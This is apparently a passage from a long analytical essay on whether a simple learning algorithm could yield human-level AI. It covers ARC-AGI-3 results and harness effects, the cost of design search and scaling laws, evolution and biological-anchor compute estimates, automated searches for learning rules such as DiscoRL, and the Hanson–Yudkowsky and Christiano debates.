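A direct way to look for such a gap is to give people and machines a problem that neither has seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with simple video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

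The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make every game unlike existing ones. Players therefore can't use much of the everyday knowledge that helped people in the platform game of Dubey and colleagues. The games still rely on Spelke's core knowledge of objects and agents, which would give people an advantage if they inherit it. If a model trained from random weights does well, it must have learned something that serves the same purpose.

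The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each completed level:

level score = [min(1.15, h ÷ a)]²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. An AI that uses 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

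When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Clearing only the first level of every five-level game at human efficiency would have given about 6.7%, so the models made very little progress. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. This figure doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

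By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That harness lets a model carry forward notes it has saved. With a different harness, which preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This was presumably with the second harness, because a model that efficient on so many levels would probably have scored higher than 62.7%.

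The choice of harness had a large effect on scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result in the standard one. TNW also notes that many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

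Part of the earlier gap therefore came from discarding what a model had already worked out. People remember their thinking from one move to the next, so letting a model do the same doesn't seem to give it an unfair advantage. The improvement also fits the pattern in DeepSeek's work, where a change that is simple to describe can make a large difference.

Other features of the test limit what Astra's score can show. The test counts actions but not the thinking between them. The standard run cost about $26,000, or some $470 for each of the 55 games in the test set, although people finish most of the games within a few minutes. Developers could also train models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, because a Google model used their colour code even though it wasn't in the prompt. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are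 deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this strategy harder but not impossible.

*ARC-AGI-3* argued in March that AI reasoning works only where training covers the subject and a program can check the answers exactly. It also said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach. Six months later, in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra's results as a step change, including in how efficiently it learned. The claim about adaptation now looks wrong, at least for short games. The claim about checking answers may still hold, because a program can check exactly whether a player has won a game.

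Progress has been similarly fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for Astra. Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43 between those results, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

The research organisation METR estimates the time horizon of AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at under four minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person two days, because much ordinary work has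 no clear test of success and depends on knowing the people involved.

### What models get from human text

The main objection to counting these results as support for the simple-learner view is that language models learn from human writing. Evolved brains produced that writing, and it reflects how people divide the world into objects, explain one another's behaviour and break problems into steps. A model might therefore acquire the products of evolved machinery without anyone having to build the machinery. Its short program would then be only a small part of a full description of what its abilities depend on.

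At about four letters a token and Nielsen's figure of 1 bit a letter, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens of text contain around 130 trillion bits, or 16 terabytes. That is some 200,000 times the capacity of the constrained part of the human genome. Most of the text concerns facts that no genome contains, but even a tiny fraction of it could hold a detailed account of how people think.

Byrnes argues that imitation of human text explains most of what language models can do and limits how far they can go. He contrasts them with the deaf children of Nicaragua, who invented a grammatical sign language, and says that a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing grammar. One reader replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents with no language data developed shared signals and combined them to describe places and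 actions. The agents had shared goals that required them to communicate, and the researchers had added a pressure to keep the vocabulary small. The experiment is some evidence that simple learners can invent rudiments of language under the right conditions, though the agents' signals were far simpler than the children's language.

The objection about human data doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, since neither learned from human games. But they had perfectly clear goals and could play millions of practice games. No system has learned anything close to the full range of human skills without human data, so nobody has tested the strongest form of the view that a simple learning system could reproduce human intelligence.

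Models can now also go beyond their training text in some subjects. After learning from human writing, they can try many solutions to a problem and learn from those that a program has checked. OpenAI says that Astra has contributed to solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, and those solutions could not have been in its training text. The model may still depend on human text for the concepts and methods that made the solutions possible.

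The objection is much stronger as a claim about the brain than as a forecast about AI. If children need evolved machinery to learn what they do, a language model's success doesn't show otherwise, because the model had help from its training text. But developers already have that text, and if a simple learner can extract what it needs from 33 trillion tokens, they don't have to reproduce the evolved machinery piece by piece.

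### Whether language models lack a core ability

Byrnes thinks that language models will never reach full human intelligence, because they lack its simple core. He says developers make up for this with huge amounts of computation and laborious work on each new skill. He points out that groups of people can start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no outside help. In 2025 he said he believed that no language model would ever do this without human intervention, even after further training, but he did not argue for that belief there.

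He illustrates the difference with a restaurant. To teach a language model to run one, developers might collect files from successful restaurants or build a simulated restaurant for practice. A person who takes over a restaurant learns by doing the job. DeepSeek's separate training for coding and mathematics resembles the developers' approach, while Astra's performance in unfamiliar games looks more like learning on the job. Astra worked out goals and rules that nobody had explained to it, and ARC Prize reports that it wrote them down as logical rules in its own shorthand. That counts against Byrnes's claim if the claim is that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task from their own experience.

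But the games are much easier than running a restaurant in some respects. They are short and have few possible actions, and mistakes do little harm. A model's weights also normally stay fixed while it plays, so whatever it learns exists only in its notes and retained reasoning. This may be why the choice of harness mattered so much. Running a business takes months of learning that builds on itself, and nobody has shown that notes are enough for that. So AI systems have not yet met Byrnes's own test. One reader thought it was too demanding, since most people also work under a manager who assigns tasks and keeps the project on track.

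Another reader, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, doubted that the missing ability was in the cortex. Language models already build a predictive model of the world, as the cortex seems to do, but they have nothing like the subcortical circuits that direct it. If that is right, developers may need to add components to a language model but not replace its learning algorithm.

There is a similar disagreement over the performance of rival architectures. A third reader observed that several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well but not much better. These designs carry a running summary of earlier text instead of comparing each token with all the others. The reader concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. If so, many designs work, and the choice among them matters less than the amount of data and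 computation, which would fit the simple-learner view.

Someone else answered that the whole approach could be the bottleneck. All these networks learn by backpropagation, mostly by predicting the next token in similar collections of text, so they could all lack the same thing. Their similar scores may also reflect how researchers choose what to publish, because a new design attracts little interest unless it performs nearly as well as the transformer. Architectures also don't all perform equally well. Byrnes cites a 2020 comparison in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved at different rates as they grew.

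Near-parity is therefore good evidence that developers have some freedom in how a network passes information along, but it provides little evidence about learning rules that nobody has tried at scale. If a system with a very different learning rule matched these models using far less data, that would support Byrnes's claim that the models lack something important.

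## What it costs to find a design by trial and error

The transformer fits in a few hundred lines of code, but the code doesn't show how many experiments its designers needed. The number of trials depends mostly on how the choices in a design affect one another.

### Twenty choices

Suppose engineers building a learning machine face 20 choices with two options each, such as which of two learning rules to use. If the effect of each choice doesn't depend on the others, they can find the best design in 21 training runs by testing a starting design, then switching one choice at a time and keeping each switch that helps. But if the effect of each choice depends on all the others, the engineers can't use the result for one combination to predict the result for another, and they may have to try all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

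One reader of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) cost about $200,000. The reader took this to be very roughly the number of operations a human brain performs in a lifetime.

| How the 20 choices interact | Runs | Cost at $200,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 21 | $4.2 million |
| Only within four groups of five | 125 | $25 million |
| Only in pairs | 211 | $42 million |
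| All together | Up to 1,048,576 | About $210 billion |

The same reader expected the price of a run to fall to about $30,000 in five years. In an exhaustive search, that saving would pay for fewer than three extra choices, because each choice doubles the number of combinations. Having many designs that work would help much more. If one combination in a thousand is good enough, random trials will find one after an average of 1,000 runs, which would cost $200 million at $200,000 a run.

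DeepSeek's attempt to widen the signal between blocks shows how design changes can interact. Widening the signal often made training unstable without a second change, a rule that would not have helped the old design because it didn't have this instability. An engineer who tested the two changes separately could have rejected both. An engineer who understood why the first run failed would have needed only a few more runs, which is one reason Turing expected experimenters to outpace natural selection.

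### Testing designs at small scale

Engineers rarely run every trial at full size. A test that uses a thousandth of the computation costs $200, which cuts the cost of even the exhaustive search from $210 billion to $210 million. But small tests help only if designs that do well in them also do well at full size.

Scaling laws help engineers check this. They train models of several sizes, measure the error L of each, and fit a curve such as:

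L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computation used in training, L₀ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b come from the fit. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error on a set of its own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Particular abilities were harder to predict. On a test of judging bets by their odds rather than their outcomes, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

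Good hyperparameters for a small model can be bad ones for a large model. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width so that the best hyperparameters stay nearly the same. With the Adam optimiser, for example, a network ten times as wide needs a tenth of the learning rate in its middle layers. They tuned a model with 40 million weights, used the same hyperparameters for a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, and beat the published results for that model. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the larger model once. The method doesn't cover every hyperparameter, and it doesn't help choose between architectures.

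Byrnes believes that OpenAI trained the full GPT-3 only once, with settings extrapolated from smaller models. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he suggests that a new, brain-like learning algorithm might also need as few as one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller studies. The small studies would then account for most of the cost. GPT-3 was an easier case, though, because it was a larger version of a design that already worked.

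Small tests can also mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a range of smaller runs to work out how to spend extra computation. Their fit implied that ten times as much computation should go to training a model about five times as large on less than twice as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher after a similar amount of training computation. Hoffmann's team traced part of the earlier mistake to an untested interaction between the learning-rate schedule and the length of a run. Kaplan's team had not adjusted the schedule to the length of each run.

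The ranking of designs can also change with scale. Suppose design A has a removable error (the part above L₀) of 1.00 in a small test, while design B has 1.10. If A improves with b = 0.05 and B with b = 0.07, B overtakes A once both have about 117 times as much computation as in the test. With 10,000 times as much, B's removable error is 9% lower than A's. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' vision transformers followed this pattern, catching up with convolutional networks on a larger set of images. Engineers can detect such reversals by testing each design at several sizes, as long as the trends continue at larger ones.

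A design whose benefits appear only after long experience is harder to test in short runs. If a learning rule mainly helps a machine build up expertise over months, an hour-long run may not reveal its advantage. The ability Byrnes thinks language models lack is of this kind.

### The price of repeating evolution

Natural selection found the human brain by trial and error, so some researchers have tried to calculate how much computation it would take to repeat the search. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, started with the 10¹⁹ insects alive today and gave each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. They multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which made 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron for one second takes anything from about 1 FLOP to 10 billion, depending on the detail. Finally, they supposed that a computer had one year to repeat a billion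 years of evolution:

10²⁵ neurons × (1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second) × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second

They gave the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their lower end is a thousand times smaller than these inputs imply. This hardly affects their conclusion, because the fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and a century of growth at the recent rate would have raised this to only about 10³¹.

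An engineer trying to build intelligence could skip much of what evolution did. Evolution also shaped immune systems, kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and often selected against intelligence because large brains have disadvantages. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding these inefficiencies could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computation, but they had no good way to choose between these numbers. A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOP per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would cost $2 × 10²³ at the 2025 price. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce the cost to two million trillion dollars, while saving 25 would reduce it to two cents.

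The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to simulate the animals' environment. If that environment had to be physically detailed, simulating it could take far more computing power than simulating the brains. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that such an environment would produce human-level intelligence.

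### What our own existence can tell us

Even the largest figure in that range assumes that a planet like Earth usually produces intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, people who wonder how they evolved will find themselves on a planet that produced intelligence. This is an observer selection effect, because no one would exist on the other planets to observe the failure.

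Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone in the heads case is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails case are, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

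Under the self-indication assumption, our existence strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers like us if it evolved often. This support is strong enough to outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion almost without looking at the world. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look for evidence that we wouldn't be guaranteed to observe just because we exist.

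Octopuses, elephants and crows became intelligent separately from humans, so it is unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal takes extraordinary luck. Octopuses have good memories and use tools, yet their last common ancestor with people, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. But all these animals inherited neurons, which could themselves have evolved by luck, and an octopus's way of thinking may not be one that evolution could extend to human level. The absence of a second species with human technology is weak evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

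Timing gives another clue. Call an evolutionary step "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs n hard steps, the chance of finishing them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had another 1.1 billion habitable years left, so among successful planets with seven hard steps, the share that finish as early as Earth did is:

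(4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷ ≈ 21%

With a hundred hard steps, the share would be about 3 in 10 billion. So Earth's history is hard to explain if intelligence needed a long series of lucky accidents, though a few very unlikely ones remain possible. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, because hard steps in successful histories tend to be spread out and that period is a very short part of the total.

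### Cotra's biological anchors

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives six estimates of the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each estimate starts from a biological quantity and assumes roughly the methods available in 2020.

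| Estimate | What it starts from | Median FLOP for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A learner with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
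| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every estimate was too low.

The lifetime estimate assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person. She then raised the median to 10²⁸, reasoning that companies could already have afforded the lower amounts and had not produced such an AI.

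For the genome estimate, she supposed that researchers could search among compact descriptions of a brain, as evolution did. Testing each change would still take years of simulated life, because the ability to learn new skills shows itself slowly. With a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, trials that last about five years (1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) and some 2 billion trials, the total is:

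10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10³³ FLOP

Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly find an architecture this compact. In ordinary networks, each parameter takes part in up to about 100 operations at a time, but in this one each would have to control millions.

The evolution estimate is close to the 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP that Shulman and Bostrom's calculation gives for the neuron models that need the least computation. The estimate isn't an upper limit if intelligence evolved on Earth through unusual luck, or if simulating the environment takes more computation than simulating the brains, though people sometimes treat it as one.

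To get from these estimates to a date, Cotra projected how much computation the largest project could buy each year as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirements, for instance by half every three years for the short-horizon estimate. The probability of affordable transformative AI in year t is then:

P(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the weight on estimate i, and Pᵢ(t) is the chance that the largest affordable run is big enough if that estimate is right. Suppose a project can afford a run of exactly the median size under the short-horizon estimate. That estimate then adds 0.20 × 0.5 = 10 percentage points. If the chance under the lifetime estimate is 90%, it adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 points. Swapping the two weights would raise their combined contribution from 14.5 points to 20.5.

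The resulting median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, partly because she thought AI that automated AI research might be transformative enough and easier to train. In late 2023, she gave a median of about 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The biological quantities had changed little, so these revisions came mostly from new judgments about what kind of AI would be transformative enough and how to train it.

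### The dispute over the lifetime estimate

Byrnes thinks Cotra gave the lifetime estimate too little weight. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people can understand but have not yet discovered, and that is very different from today's neural networks. If so, the data requirements of existing networks are weak evidence of how much data the new algorithm would need. The missing algorithm would also explain why companies have not trained such a system.

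He also rejects the extra factor of 1,000. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already converts the brain's activity into computer operations, so he thinks a further penalty for clumsy human engineering would be double counting. He expects well-written code to need less computation than a simulation of neurons, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster than it could simulate the circuits of a pocket calculator. On these assumptions, he thinks there is at least a 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million, and that engineers would have industrial-scale systems within ten years of understanding the algorithm.

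The argument about double counting seems right if engineers find the brain's algorithm. But the lifetime estimate then covers the compute needed to use the algorithm and leaves out the work of finding it. If full-size runs took little compute, researchers could do many more of them, which would make the search easier, but the number they need would still be unknown. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* therefore makes a good case that progress could be abrupt after the discovery, but a much weaker case about when the discovery will happen.

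Yudkowsky objected to the method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that how much one needs doesn't determine how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody should have expected human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he found Cotra's estimates useful mainly for setting rough bounds.

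Yudkowsky's objection is strong against any claim that one of these biological quantities gives the right date, because a new algorithm could reduce the computation required by a factor that no trend would predict. The objection is weaker against the claim that more computation makes success more likely, since scale has clearly mattered.

The computation used to train current models also makes the middle of Cotra's range look less secure. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each active weight and token, so the initial training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens, used around 10²⁵ FLOP. That is ten times Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, but a millionth of her short-horizon median. Models trained at this scale can evidently do a lot of useful intellectual work. The higher estimates could still be right if the abilities these models lack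 are much harder to add.

### Engineers who write the learning algorithm

Cotra's genome and evolution estimates assume that a computer will search for a learner. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that engineers will write the learning algorithm themselves. In his comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, the human genome corresponds to the program they write, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run. He therefore doubts that the genome's size is a good guide to how many parameters training has to find.

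He argues partly from history, noting that the Wright brothers didn't breed thousands of random aircraft and that people had designed every well-known learning algorithm directly. He also argues that automated search suits programs that are quick to test and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier qualifies because it runs in milliseconds and has to capture countless details about how things look. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run and, in his view, works by a few simple principles, so it meets neither condition.

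He accepts that engineers will automate the choice of hyperparameters, but he doubts that a computer will do most of the fundamental design work and produce a mind its builders don't understand. He expects such a tangled design to run far more slowly than a program written by people, because neither programmers nor their software tools could find ways to make it more efficient.

The rule about when to automate is sensible, but Byrnes assumes that the right learning algorithm is simple when he applies it. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on intricate evolved machinery would expect the algorithm to be complicated, which would make automated search more attractive. The cost of testing remains a problem on either view.

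### Automated searches that found learning rules

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) started their search with empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The search could fill these parts from a set of 65 basic operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a vector by a scalar. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and ready-made machine-learning methods.

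The search picked ten programs at random from a population, copied the best one, changed the copy at random and removed the oldest program in the population. A change might insert or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole part or alter a single number. Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹², so purely random search made little progress on harder tasks.

Each test took very little computation, however, because the researchers used simple tasks made from shrunken images. One processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. Typical experiments ran 100 to 1,000 worker processes for five days, enough for 86 billion to 4.3 trillion tests. At $200,000 a test, even the lower number would cost about $17 quadrillion, about 150 times the world's annual output.

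The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. The researchers had used other neural networks to label the data, which may have made networks the natural solution. When they switched to real images, the search found programs that beat a simple hand-designed network and used known techniques such as averaging weights over time. With little training data, the programs added noise, much like a standard defence against overfitting. These results show that selection can find good learning rules without anyone supplying the mathematics, at least when the tasks are tiny.

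Other teams searched for rules in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for formulas that measure a learner's error. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which uses the prediction error δ from the chess example. Starting from an existing algorithm, it found two improved versions, similar to methods researchers had recently designed by hand. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reported that a learning rule discovered entirely in toy environments also worked on Atari games, though not as well as the best methods.

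In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, also at DeepMind, went further with a system called DiscoRL. Many agents play games at once and learn by the same rule, which is a neural network. The network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. It starts with random weights, so its first instructions are useless. The system then calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' performance, adjusts the rule to improve it, and repeats. Agents can also make predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, and some of these came to signal that a large reward was near.

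Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and tested it on games that weren't used to discover it, including three-dimensional ones. They discovered a second rule using a wider set of environments. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the number and variety of training environments increased.

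*GREMLIN* (2026) puts the experience used to develop Disco57 at about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all. At the common rate of 15 steps a second, that is about 72 years of continuous play. *GREMLIN* followed the same procedure with 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer, in simpler environments where agents receive a few numbers instead of images. Its researchers chose short training runs mainly to save money and did not establish that the search had stopped improving.

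DiscoRL could use so little experience partly because it calculated which way to adjust every weight of the rule, while Real and colleagues had to make random changes and keep the ones that worked. DiscoRL also corrected the rule while agents were still learning, rather than waiting an agent's whole lifetime for one score. Correcting the rule this early may favour rules that help quickly over rules that take longer to help.

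In 2021, Byrnes said he knew of no automated search that had produced a state-of-the-art learning algorithm. DiscoRL is now a counterexample, at least for games. Part of his broader argument still holds, because people designed the agents' networks, the form of the rule network and the gradient descent that changes the weights. The search also covered tasks with clear scores that agents could repeat millions of times. The same kind of search for a rule that learns a profession over several years would take vastly more computation.

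### AI agents as experimenters

Language models can guide trial and error. In 2025, DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each result automatically and keeps the best versions to change further. The system sped up one important calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, which shortened their training by 1%. Because a language model is trained on text describing many methods that people have tried, its suggestions are much better than the random edits in AutoML-Zero. The approach still needs a quick and reliable way to score each program.

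The saving from AI agents depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose a researcher's time costs $5,000 for each trial. In a test that uses $200 of computation, labour makes up 96% of the cost, and an agent could remove most of it. In a run that uses $200,000 of computation, labour is 2.4% of the cost, so an agent that just does the researcher's work saves very little. To save more, it would have to choose better experiments and so need fewer runs.

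Choosing better experiments takes judgment as well as engineering skill. Agents that could write and run experiments but judged the results poorly would lower the cost of testing many designs at small scale. People would still have to decide which designs deserve an expensive run, and whether each failure came from a bad idea or from one wrong setting.

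## How many people the discovery would take

Even if AI agents run most of the experiments, someone has to think of designs worth testing. If human-level AI depends on a few big ideas, a small group could find them and get far ahead of everyone else. If it depends on thousands of small ones, a whole industry will probably have to share the work, and no group is likely to stay far ahead for long.

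### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008 and in front of an audience in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team that adds some deep insights of its own to those already published. The AI can reprogram itself, and it then overtakes the rest of the world. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality, "definitely not one" and not a thousand. Later in the same debate, he said that one or two might be enough to give the machine its decisive advantage.

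Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the vast stock of facts, routines and strategies it has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York, which has many badly placed roads and subways. Someone could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in its people and the specific things they do. Similarly, a machine in a basement would start with far less knowledge than the rest of the world has already accumulated.

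Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became unusually productive, even at improving its own tools, and a few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

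In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argued that powerful architectural insights are rare. Researchers have found that most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements and that widely useful innovations are rarer, and an insight into thinking in general would have to be useful almost everywhere. The biggest changes in human history, including farming and industry, raised the rate of growth without immediately letting the world support many more people. Hanson inferred that these changes worked mainly by helping innovations spread.

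His other reasons came from AI research. Older researchers told him that supposedly new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat, whose early program Eurisko had impressed Yudkowsky, had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. And most successes had come when cheaper hardware let researchers apply old methods more vigorously.

Yudkowsky had a good answer to the historical reasons. Everyone who has ever competed or traded had essentially the same brain architecture, so we can't learn from economic history what a better one would do. He instead compared humans with chimpanzees, which contribute nothing to science. Hanson attributed the human lead to culture rather than brain architecture.

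Yudkowsky also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might mean that a general feature of the brain matters a great deal. Hanson replied that differences in brain chemistry could produce the same pattern, or that people with different talents might tend to have children together. Both explanations fit the evidence about people, so neither side could use it to settle the matter.

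### How their predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky both made predictions about AI that we can now roughly check. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, Lenat's attempt to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Hanson had thought promising. But Hanson was right that content matters, since language models depend on a vast amount of human text. Yudkowsky had expected a machine with the right architecture to absorb such content from the internet by itself. This is closer to how language models learn than Lenat's method was, although no small, isolated project produced such a model.

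Hanson judged the importance of hardware better than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and guessed that an ordinary 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Nearly all the most capable systems since then have depended on rapidly growing amounts of computation. This doesn't refute his guess about what the best possible program would need, but someone who relied on it would have been badly surprised by how AI developed.

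Hanson also predicted more accurately whether AI projects would share their work. Yudkowsky compared the projects to separate species because each wrote its own code and used little of what the others had learned. Hanson expected projects to settle on common designs as the field matured. Most leading developers now use some version of the transformer, and an improvement to one model often helps others. Yudkowsky was partly right about learned knowledge, since developers can't easily merge two large networks that started from different random weights.

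These results favour Hanson on how AI has developed so far, but they don't settle how many insights remain.

### Christiano's twenty graduate students

Paul Christiano distinguished how many people AI would need from how many deep ideas it would need. A reader commenting on *Brains and backprop* recalled asking him how many important theoretical insights AI still needed. According to the reader, Christiano answered "plausibly zero or one" and added that the field had not had such an insight since the 1980s.

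Christiano then gave a more precise scenario, in which 20 good graduate students from 1990 receive a big budget and the computers, software tools, data and all other 2017 technology except AI. He found it plausible that within three years they could come close to the state of the art in learning from labelled examples and from rewards. That would take 60 person-years of work to cover ground that had taken the field 27 years.

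Christiano thought the students would more likely than not succeed if they could also ask one yes-or-no question a month, such as whether to explore a particular approach. Over three years, that is only 36 bits of advice. He conceded that the advice would be a huge advantage, but didn't think it could replace a real theoretical insight. So if the students succeeded with it, the period probably contained no insight too difficult for them to find.

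He admitted that with so little labour, the students would probably not set records on any particular task, though he thought they would get within a few years of the best results. They might also miss some methods for generating images. He was less confident about students from the 1970s, who would not have known that training networks by backpropagation was a promising route.

While writing about AI safety, he had independently thought of the method behind AlphaGo Zero and of another well-known method, in which one network generates images and a second is trained to detect the fakes. He took this as a sign that the ideas were natural. But making a method work is harder than thinking of it, and he agreed that credit reasonably goes to the people who do the harder part.

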